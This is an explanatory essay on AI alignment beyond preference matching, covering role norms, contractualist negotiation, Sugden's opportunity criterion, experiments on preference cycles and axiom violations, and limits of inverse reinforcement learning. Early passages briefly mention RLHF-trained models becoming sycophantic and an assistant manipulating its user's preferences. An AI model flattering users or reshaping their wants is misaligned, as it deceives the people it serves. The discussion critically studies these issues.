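Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the norms that suit their roles instead of with preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

Suppose Tom tells his assistant on Sunday that he is saving for a deposit on a flat, and asks it to block any unplanned purchase over $100. On Thursday night he tells it to order a $600 camera. An assistant that aims to satisfy Tom's preferences must decide which instruction expresses them. The order for the camera is more recent, but Tom gave a reason for the spending limit. Armstrong's procedure would give each instruction a weight.

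According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what its user wants, or which option is better when the choice is hard. It recognises that the user's values can take priority over his immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. Tom's assistant would therefore remind him of what he said on Sunday. If he saves $300 a month, it would also point out that the camera will delay the deposit by two months. It would then ask what he wants to do, and order the camera if he still wants it. It doesn't need its own ranking of cameras and flats to do any of this. But if Tom told it to charge the camera to his flatmate's card without asking, it would refuse, because a good assistant also respects other people.

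An assistant that only tried to satisfy Tom's preferences could succeed by changing them, for example by persuading him to want whatever is easiest to buy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this objection, and also argues that when someone has preferences at several levels, it is unclear which level should have authority. *Position* (2026) also rejects preference matching, and cites research in which RLHF made models sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear.

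Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already relies on role norms more than its usual description suggests. The people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would want for themselves, so their preferences are evidence about a standard for assistants.

### Who sets the norms

A common argument for combining everyone's preferences comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If every person and the AI system satisfy the expected-utility axioms, people have the same beliefs, and the system prefers X to Y whenever everyone does, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premise that people satisfy the axioms, and they doubt that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's without a further moral argument.

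Some critics of preference-based models would have the people affected by a system negotiate its norms instead. For instance, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, so adding up their preferences would favour it. The copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair agreement might give them a veto. Philosophers call this approach contractualist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies it literally by using legal contracts to govern companies' AI agents, without relying on the agents' own preferences or benevolence.

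People may fail to agree, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can also run its own version. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, though they hope that people would at least agree on minimal safety standards.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) supports the contractualist approach but notes that one can seldom work out what hypothetical negotiators with perfect information and unlimited time would agree to, so it recommends approximations that suit the time and information available. Real negotiation avoids this guesswork, but Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that groups with more resources may dominate it. Li's hospital example also shows how hard it can be to say whose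 norms apply. Nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for patients, while physicians focus on diagnosis and treatment, so an assistant that averaged their judgements might suit neither.

### Sugden's opportunity criterion

The economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, has developed an alternative standard for judging markets and other institutions. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he describes it as the opportunity for each person, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on, even if they would choose differently tomorrow.

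Sugden (2021), in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this to choosing a pension at age 30. You want a larger pension even if you don't know whether you will spend it on a cruise or leave it to a home for stray dogs. Sugden is addressing citizens who want to know what institutions can do for them, not a planner who wants to make them better off.

*Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) defines a Strong Opportunity Criterion for an economy in which people exchange goods they already own. A market meets the criterion if supply equals demand and one of two conditions holds for every exchange that any group of people could carry out among themselves. Either each member can already make their part of the exchange, or at least one of them could get the same goods and have more money left.

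Suppose apples cost $2 each and Ann considers selling three to Bob. At $6, both can already make this trade on the market. Ann has no reason to accept $5, because she can sell the apples for $6 elsewhere, and Bob likewise has no reason to pay $7. The market therefore doesn't prevent any deal that both might want.

The same reasoning works for any number of people and goods. When a group makes an exchange, the members' net gains, valued at market prices, add up to zero, because whatever one member gives up, another receives. If each member's net gain is zero, everyone can already make their part of the exchange at market prices. Otherwise, someone has a net loss, and that person could have had the same goods and more money by trading at market prices. Sugden concludes that every competitive equilibrium, in which everyone can trade at the same prices and supply equals demand, meets the criterion.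 The proof assumes that people want more money, but not that their choices are consistent.

He also proves that the converse nearly holds. Suppose a trading institution lets Ann buy apples at $1 or sell them at $3, while Bob must buy at $3 or sell at $1. With only these two people, the institution can meet the criterion. But if a third person joins on Bob's terms, that person and Bob could trade apples with each other at $2, which the institution doesn't allow, so it no longer meets the criterion. As an economy grows by adding copies of the same people, only arrangements close to a single price for each good still meet the criterion.

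Sugden's earlier paper *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) models a market in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational, and the result still meets his opportunity criterion. The criterion doesn't rule out every loss that a money pump can cause. A stamp collector who pays $3 to go round a cycle of trades could do what she wanted at each step, and Sugden treats people as responsible for their choices, rational or not. The criterion also doesn't address distribution, so a market can meet it even when one person owns nearly everything.

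### Whether the ranking comes back

Both alternatives face the same objection. Anyone who has to act under conflict must still put one option ahead of another, so the inconsistency that the alternatives were meant to avoid returns when norms or opportunities are weighed. Suppose the camera's price goes up at midnight and Tom falls asleep before answering his assistant, which must either order the camera or wait. A norm of honouring his plans favours waiting. If the shop accepts returns, a norm of keeping his options open favours ordering. Someone has to decide which norm comes first. If the assistant decides differently each time, it might order the camera, return it for a $30 fee and then order it again.

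Defenders of role norms can answer that the assistant may have picked between options it leaves unranked. This answer works for a single choice, but the $30 fee comes from a series of choices. For a series, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they accept consistency within a narrow context, such as shopping or planning a trip, and deny only that an agent needs one ranking across every part of life.

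But different contexts often draw on the same money and time. Suppose the assistant pays $50 more for a flight that saves Tom an hour, but refuses to pay $15 for a grocery delivery that would also save him an hour. Like the hospital administrator with no single price per life, it pays more than it needs to for the time it saves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could let the assistant put one price on Tom's time in all such purchases and still leave political freedom and material security unranked. This seems like the right response, but the need for consistency then depends on how much different decisions share a budget. An assistant that manages most of someone's life could therefore need a great deal of consistency.

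Negotiation can also produce inconsistent norms. Majority voting can lead to a cycle, as it did for the company board. Requiring everyone to agree prevents this when each person has a consistent ranking of the norms, but it leaves norms unranked wherever people disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can fairly reply that people will find it easier to agree on a few norms than on a scale for ranking all possible outcomes, but the unranked cases will still be the ones that people found hardest.

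Sugden has a stronger answer when judging a single market, because his test doesn't require deciding which of a person's conflicting choices is right. Comparing two institutions is harder. In the 2021 response, Sugden accepts that his criterion only separates markets that meet it from those that don't, and sketches an extension. If two economies with different prices remove the barriers between them and settle on common prices, people can make more exchanges with one another, so opportunity increases in his sense. But some individuals may lose options because the things they buy now cost more. *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets* proposes accepting such a reform only if people can also stick to their initial choices, and shows how redistribution could make free trade meet this condition.

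People may also want different opportunities as voters and as shoppers. Sugden describes a small town whose residents might vote to keep its traditional shops but would buy from a new hypermarket if it opened. He says neither preference has more authority, and that he is advising people as participants in markets. He would let democratic decisions settle whether to follow that advice. This is consistent, but it means the town can't use his criterion to decide whether to admit the hypermarket.

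The conflict is sharpest when a person wants to limit their own later choices. Suppose Tom asks his bank on Sunday for an account that he can't withdraw from for a year, then demands the money on Thursday. The bank can't grant both requests, because a lock that Tom can undo on Thursday doesn't bind him. Sugden's standard, taken literally, favours Tom's preference at the time of each choice, so it supports both. Christian Schubert objected that people may legitimately want to develop themselves by constraining their future opportunities. Sugden replied that such wishes are less common than Schubert suggests, but in 2021 he conceded that his scepticism about how often people recognise their own self-control problems was "perhaps too casual".

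## Whether people's inconsistencies are mistakes

Making a person's inconsistent preferences consistent means replacing some of their choices with ones they didn't make. This respects their wishes if they disown the inconsistent choices once they notice them, but overrides their wishes if they understand the inconsistency and stand by it. Experimenters have tried to find out which is more common, but they have also had to establish how inconsistent people are.

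### Cycles that may only be changes of mind

The best-known evidence that people's preferences form cycles comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which a bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $28 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40 (in 2007 dollars). Tversky expected people to pick the riskier of two neighbouring gambles, because the chances are hard to tell apart and people would go by the prize. He expected them to pick the safer gamble when choosing between the two ends of the range, where the difference in the chances is obvious, and this would complete a cycle.

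Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their answers. Each person's answers to the same pair varied, so Tversky counted them as preferring whichever gamble they picked more than half the time. By this standard, some of the eight had cyclic preferences.

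Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this standard can indicate a cycle where there is none. In their example, a student keeps offering his supervisor a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her ranking is consistent every day, but a majority vote among her three rankings produces a cycle, as it did for the company board.

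Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices. For every three options, such a mixture requires that

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1.

If someone ranks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, they must hold both rankings at once at least 80% of the time, so they must rank x over z at least that often. Someone who picked x over z only 70% of the time would fail this test, even though their majority choices contain no cycle. The supervisor just passes, because the minimum in that case is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is exactly how often the supervisor makes the third choice.

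Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of these inequalities, but only one did so by clearly more than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two failed the test significantly, and both came from the same person. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so two or three failures would be unsurprising even if everyone's rankings were consistent. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture could produce.

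Tversky's standard treats a person's minority answers as departures from a fixed preference, while Regenwetter and colleagues treat every answer as a true expression of the ranking the person holds at that moment. The percentages alone can't always show which reading is right. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but accidentally picks the wrong option a third of the time, will produce exactly the same percentages as the supervisor.

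*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) questions the assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for each choice. Birnbaum and others prefer to estimate how often people choose by mistake by asking them the same questions more than once in a short period. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (Ranyard and Taylor) describes a review of six replications of Tversky's task. The review fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The model fitted most people's choices well, and many people's majority choices formed cycles of the kind it predicts. This is some evidence for real cycles, because there is no obvious reason why random changes of mind would produce the predicted ones.

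Firm cycles therefore seem to be less common than Tversky's experiment suggested, and changeable rankings more common. The two need different remedies. The supervisor has no contradiction to correct, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices would give all three meeting places the same score. An assistant couldn't use these scores to help choose where to meet, and would do better to find out where she is teaching that day.

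### Inconsistent budgets and wealth

Experiments with budgets can measure how costly a person's inconsistencies are. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman had nearly 1,200 Dutch adults each divide a budget between two assets 25 times, at prices that changed each time. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to do so. The average score on Afriat's index was about 0.88. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after the economists adjusted for income and education.

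This fits the view that inconsistent choices are often poor ones. But wealth might give people more practice with financial decisions, or some other ability might help people both build wealth and choose consistently. The study doesn't show that the participants would have wanted to change their choices. A high consistency score doesn't guarantee good choices either. Someone who always spent the whole budget on the same asset would score a perfect 1, even when the other asset was cheaper and just as likely to pay.

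### Telling an unranked pair from a tie

Forced choices can also hide the fact that a person hasn't ranked two options, so some experimenters have looked for other signs of this. The economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) told people that they would be asked the same question several times in a row, then did so. A large majority still changed their answers on some questions. They can hardly have forgotten what they had just said, so they may have had no preference, or may have wanted to reduce their risk by varying their answers.

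Some participants also paid a small sum to have a coin decide. Indifference can't explain this, because someone who considers two options equally good gains nothing by paying. These participants might have been unable to rank the options and wanted to avoid deciding, or they might have had a complete ranking that put the coin flip above both options. Letting people pay to postpone a decision doesn't show whether they can rank the options either, because those who postpone may expect to learn more.

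Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they have no preference. In a later experiment that allowed this, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober found that the answers again fitted a mixture of consistent rankings, this time including ties. However, people may say they have no preference either because two options are tied or because they can't compare them. An experimenter could test which it is by improving one option slightly, as with Mira's matchsticks, but the improvement has to be large enough to notice, or the experimenter will mistake a tie for an unranked pair.

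### Asking people to reconsider

Leonard Savage reversed one of his own preferences because it conflicted with expected utility theory, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would resolve it after understanding what the axiom and their own choices imply.

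Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw six axioms as simple rules about coloured circles, which stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. If someone accepted transitivity, for instance, and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would give them A rather than C. About 85% of participants accepted each axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that people might accept any rule an experimenter showed them, so they also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gives people C rather than A. Only about 10% accepted these.

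The participants then made 33 choices between gambles that had led people to violate the axioms in earlier studies. They violated an axiom 30% of the time if they had accepted it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Whenever someone's choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, they then saw the choices and the axiom together on one screen. They could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing.

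| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped axiom | Left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Removing an option you didn't want changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| The same question gets the same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Take the gamble with better chances of every prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
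| Changing a part that both gambles share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The remaining few percent changed their choices but still had a conflict, or both changed their choices and dropped the axiom. Overall, people changed their choices almost four times as often as they dropped the axiom, so Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes. But the totals depend on which questions they asked, since the axiom about better chances accounts for two fifths of the conflicts. People were much more divided about independence than about transitivity.

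People who leave a conflict unresolved don't necessarily stand by it. In a version of the experiment in which people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last, probably because they had become tired.

### Insight or deference

People might also revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. The design partly guards against this, since participants could just as easily drop the rule, and the instructions said there were no right answers. The opposite rules provide a check. When people's choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed their choices 20% of the time to fit the rule and dropped the rule 35% of the time. Some people evidently follow any rule they have accepted, but this can't explain all the revisions in favour of the real axioms.

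People may revise their choices to fit independence for reasons other than seeing its point. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter experiment online with 500 people, of whom 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. The comparison isn't perfect, because those who accepted the opposite rule tended to understand the instructions less well. Still, if people had revised their choices because they saw the point of independence, the two rates should have differed.

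Scores on a test of reflective thinking support the same conclusion. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% against 30%). If the changes came from insight, the reverse pattern would be more likely. Some participants may have used the axiom to settle choices they were unsure of. One said they had found the choices that conflicted with the rules hardest, so they switched them all.

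Other experimenters have given people arguments about a specific choice instead of a general rule. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against an axiom closely related to independence, and few changed their hypothetical choices. Humphrey and Kruse repeated this in 2024 and 2025 with real money, and also found that people often kept their choices.

### When people have a reason to break the axiom

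In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the opposite rules had made the real axioms look better by comparison. They also thought Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented the gambles in a way that hid good reasons for breaking the axioms, such as wanting to avoid regret. In their own experiment, a random number determined what both gambles in a pair would pay. The table shows one pair.

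| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble 1 also offers a 42% chance of €9, while Gamble 2 offers a 38% chance. The axiom about better chances therefore requires choosing Gamble 1. But someone who chooses Gamble 1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that they would have won €30 with Gamble 2. In an earlier study with similar gambles, 42% of 90 people chose the equivalent of Gamble 2.

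Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn without showing them any opposite rules. The average acceptance rate was 61%. At the end, everyone could revise all their choices, even those who had not accepted the axiom. The economists counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up accepting it. They counted it as intentional if the person still violated the axiom at the end and did not accept it. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional.

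Much of the difference between this result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's comes from which people each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to reconsider only if they had accepted the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues limited their data in the same way, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only those who first accepted the axiom |
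|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble with better chances | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Treat gambles with the same chances alike | 75% | 45% |
| Changing a shared part changes nothing | 91% | 63% |

Leaving out people who never accepted the axiom excludes some who rejected it on principle. But including them means counting some violations as intentional that may not have been. A person might decline to let a rule choose for them because they enjoy choosing, or because they expect to follow the rule anyway. If they then violate it and don't bother to revise anything, the violation counts as intentional. In the experiment, people kept their original decision about the axiom about 90% of the time. The clearest rejections came from people who accepted an axiom, saw that it conflicted with their choices and then dropped it. These made up at most 29% of the intentional violations, because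 in the rest people never changed their minds about the axiom.

Presentation also had a large effect. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people only the prizes and chances for each gamble, without showing what the other gamble would have paid. None of them chose a gamble with worse chances, whereas 52% of the original participants had done so at least once. If regret explains the difference, the original participants may not have been inconsistent. Winning nothing when you could have won €30 may be a worse outcome than just winning nothing, much as taking the last apple differs from taking one of several. Whether these choices violate an axiom then depends on whether it is reasonable to care about regret.

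### What the newest replication adds

In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes for only two of the six: transitivity, and the axiom that removing an unwanted option should not change a person's choice. They suggest that the other four may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, many people who keep choices that violate an axiom have not properly considered the violation, and experimenters can't conclude that they reject the axiom.

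The case for correcting inconsistencies is therefore strongest for cyclic preferences. An adviser who found a real cycle could show it to the client and reasonably expect them to want it removed. An adviser who corrected choices that violate independence without asking the client would often have no good evidence that the client wanted this.

Researchers can also show people their conflicting answers without mentioning an axiom. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues did this in a survey that presented the same retirement-savings decisions in different ways. On average, people revised their answers to fit independence. They could not have been deferring to a stated rule, but they may have guessed that the researchers wanted their answers to match. The patient choosing between the operation and the drug might also settle on one answer if her doctor showed her both wordings, but the doctor would have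 to ask her which answer that was.

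## What a wrong assumption of consistency costs when inferring goals

A doctor can show a patient both wordings and ask which answer she stands by. A program that recommends videos or orders groceries often has only a record of what people did, and has to work out what they want from that. This task is called reward inference, though machine-learning researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning. Every method must assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. Most assume that people act consistently apart from random errors, and if that is false, the program can learn the wrong wants.

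### A plan that reverses

Suppose Nina assigns a value of 10 to dinner at a vegetarian cafe and 6 to a doughnut. On her walk home, she reaches a doughnut shop one step before the cafe. She discounts later rewards, dividing the value of each by 1 plus the number of steps she has to wait. Three steps from the shop, the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the dinner 10/5 = 2, so she plans to eat at the cafe. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the dinner 10/2 = 5, so she buys the doughnut.

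Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. In its general form, a reward at delay d gets the weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. This formula also fits the earlier reversal between $110 in 31 days and $100 in 30 days. If k is 1 and delays are in days, the $110 is worth more at first (3.44 versus 3.23) but less on day 30 (55 versus 100).

Most reward inference methods assume exponential discounting instead, which gives a reward at delay d the weight γᵈ for some γ no greater than 1. The dinner is then worth 10γ/6 times as much as the doughnut at any distance, so Nina's plan can't reverse. An observer who assumes this and sees her buy the doughnut must conclude that she would choose it from any distance. If the steps are short, so that γ is close to 1, the observer will also conclude that she likes doughnuts more than dinner. A program that relied on this conclusion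 would order doughnuts for tomorrow's meal, although Nina would choose the cafe if asked today.

### Treating lapses as noise

Some methods of reward inference assume that people always choose the best option. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, in which the chance of choosing option a is

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(b)).

Here V(a) is the value of a, including the later rewards it is likely to lead to, and the sum runs over every option b. β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and when β is large, they pick the best option nearly every time. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with scores βV.

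The Boltzmann rule stops a single slip from ruining the inference. But it also implies that people are always more likely to choose a better option than a worse one, and that large errors are rarer than small ones. Nina's lapses don't fit this. Suppose her β is 1. At the shop door, where the doughnut feels worth 6 and the dinner 5, she buys the doughnut on 73% of evenings. An observer who applies the rule without accounting for discounting will infer that the doughnut is worth 1 more to her than the dinner, when it is worth 4 less. Watching her for longer makes the observer more certain of this, because the effect of temptation doesn't average out as random noise does.

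A model that wrongly assumes consistent preferences can still predict behavior well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could forecast this person's purchases accurately without inferring that they want to quit.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

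Evans and colleagues wrote a program that includes temptation and ignorance among the possible explanations for an agent's choices. It compares many possible agents, each defined by how much it values each option, what it believes, how steeply it discounts the future, how noisy its choices are, and whether it foresees its own reversals. A Naive agent assumes it will later weigh the options as it does now, while a Sophisticated agent knows it will be tempted. The program starts with equal probabilities across a limited range of agents and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that were likely to act as the observed agent did.

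The program is given the path of an agent walking around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops. In one case, the agent takes the shortest route towards the cafe but turns into the second doughnut shop on the way. An agent that wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the first shop, which was closer to where it started, and one that wanted the cafe throughout would have kept walking. The program infers that the agent is either very noisy or Naive. If it is Naive, it must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because it set out for the cafe, but only a little more, because it gave in on the way.

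In another case, the agent takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the second doughnut shop, as a Sophisticated agent would. But the longer route also passes the noodle shop. If that shop is closed and the agent may not have known, the program has to allow for the possibility that the agent wanted noodles and settled for the cafe.

The most useful test combines three walks, on which the agent chose doughnuts twice and took the long route to the cafe once. The program gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise. An observer who only counted choices would conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts and that the cafe walk was noise.

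Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. They told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them two earlier trips to the cafe. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the first route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the second. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop. The program also ranked temptation lower here, because it explains the walks only if the values fall within a narrow range.

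Of 50 people who saw all three walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of 7 points, this could be an even split. The result still suggests that many people don't simply count choices. But the experiments compare the program with people's guesses about an imaginary walker, so they can't show that either is right about what a real person wants. The program can also detect only the kinds of bias its designers included.

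### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program without a list of a person's biases cannot learn both the biases and the goals from behaviour unless it makes further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer who sees the behaviour π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

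Behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function, because any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does what the person did. More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict what the person would do in every situation. Whatever a program does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would rate that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

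Scientists often choose among theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Simplicity might seem to rule out absurd planners, but several of them are very simple. When Nina buys a doughnut, all of these explanations fit:

- She chooses rationally and wants doughnuts.
- She always picks what she wants least, and she hates doughnuts.
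- She wants nothing at all and buys doughnuts by reflex.

Simplicity can never separate the first two. If R gives the doughnut a reward of 1 and the dinner 0, a rational planner picks the doughnut because it has the highest reward. Under −R, the doughnut gets −1 and the dinner 0, so an anti-rational planner, which picks the option with the lowest reward, also picks the doughnut.

The same trick works for any planner p. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given its negative. Given −R, −p does what p would do given −(−R), which is R. So (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce identical behaviour, and converting a program for one pair into a program for the other takes only two minus signs. Even if an observer found the right account of Nina, an equally simple account in which she wants the exact opposite would fit her behaviour just as well, and a program that acted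 on it would try to give her whatever she most dislikes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones. For Nina, it has to include a discount curve as well as her tastes. For a real person, it would have to specify the strength of every bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account is the shortest. But in any ordinary language, a minus sign adds very little to the length of a program.

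Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people want or how they plan and can't be learned from behaviour. One such assumption in the Boltzmann rule is that β is positive. If β and every value changed sign, all the probabilities would stay the same, so only this assumption rules out an anti-rational Nina. Evans and colleagues assume that people deviate from rationality in a few particular ways. An observer could also assume that people are right about which of their choices were mistakes, but these judgements change with the order of the questions and the arguments people hear. Armstrong later looked for preferences in people's mental models instead of their behaviour alone.

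These results show that goals can't be inferred without assumptions. This isn't always a problem, since few people would object to assuming that Nina usually tries to get what she wants. But observers may disagree about finer assumptions, such as whether the doughnut was a lapse or a treat, and her purchases can't show who is right.

### Which mistaken assumptions an inference survives

If observers have to assume how wants lead to behaviour, it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inference fails. Researchers call this kind of error misspecification. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which misspecifications the standard models tolerate when the observer has unlimited data. They used two standards of success. The stricter one requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies (rules for what to do in every situation)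 in the same order as the true one. The weaker one requires only that both reward functions have the same best policies.

| What the observer gets wrong | If the observer assumes perfect choices | If the observer assumes Boltzmann choices |
|---|---|---|
| How noisy the person is (β) | No guarantee | Meets the stricter standard |
| The pattern of errors, when the best action is still the likeliest | No guarantee | Meets the weaker standard |
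| How steeply the person discounts | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| What the person's actions lead to | No guarantee | No guarantee |

This is good evidence for preferring the Boltzmann model to one that assumes perfect choices. But it doesn't help with Nina, because the second row requires the best action to be the most likely one in every situation, and at the shop door she is most likely to buy the doughnut. A third common model, which assumes that people trade reward against keeping their actions random, also tolerates a wrong noise level but not a wrong discount rate.

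A small error in the discount rate can change which plan an observer recommends. Suppose someone can stay at home, which is worth 0, or take a course that is worth x now and y one step later. They discount exponentially with γ = 0.9, so their choices depend only on x + 0.9y. The course is worth 1 if x is −8 and y is 10, but also if x is −899 and y is 1,000, so an observer can't tell these cases apart. Suppose the observer then uses the inferred rewards to make a plan with γ = 0.89. In the first case, the course is worth 0.9 and the plan includes it. In the second, it is worth −9 and the plan leaves it out. An observer who uses the same wrong rate to infer the rewards and to plan will avoid this, but only by recommending what the person already does most often.

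*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank every policy the same way, to 1. Any error in the discount rate or in what actions lead to, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one. A slight error in measuring the behaviour, which is unavoidable with limited data, can make that distance almost 1. The paper also cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that misjudging which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic.

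These theorems describe the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee against bad inferences without showing that a typical inference goes badly wrong. The problem in the example came from rewards of −899 and 1,000, and an observer who could rule out such extreme values would be much safer. But as Skalse and Abate point out, limiting the possible reward functions helps only if the true one is still among them.

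### When the observer knows about the bias

Even a correct model of a person's inconsistency may not be enough for an observer to infer their goals, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

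What this person does depends on how they deal with the reversal. A naive person buys the membership, then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person predicts this and doesn't buy it. A resolute person buys it and exercises anyway, which is the same policy that lets an agent with cyclic preferences escape a money pump. An observer therefore has to know which type the person is, as well as their discount curve.

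Suppose the observer does know that the person is Naive, has k = 1 and makes Boltzmann errors. The person's choices would be the same if buying the membership were worth 1, exercising −1 and the benefits nothing. At the gym, exercising would still be worth −1, and before buying, the person would still value buying at 1, but now because they enjoy the purchase and plan to go home afterwards. So the observer can't distinguish someone who would gain a lot from exercise from someone who just likes buying memberships. A patient adviser would tell the first to exercise and the second not to.

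Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment they consider. Unless two ways of discounting agree on the first step, a person's behaviour under one leaves their reward function too uncertain to work out what they would do under the other. The same applies to working out what a consistent version of the person would do, because exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals. Anyone who wants to correct Nina's choices as well as predict them therefore needs evidence besides those choices, even with a perfect model of her impatience.

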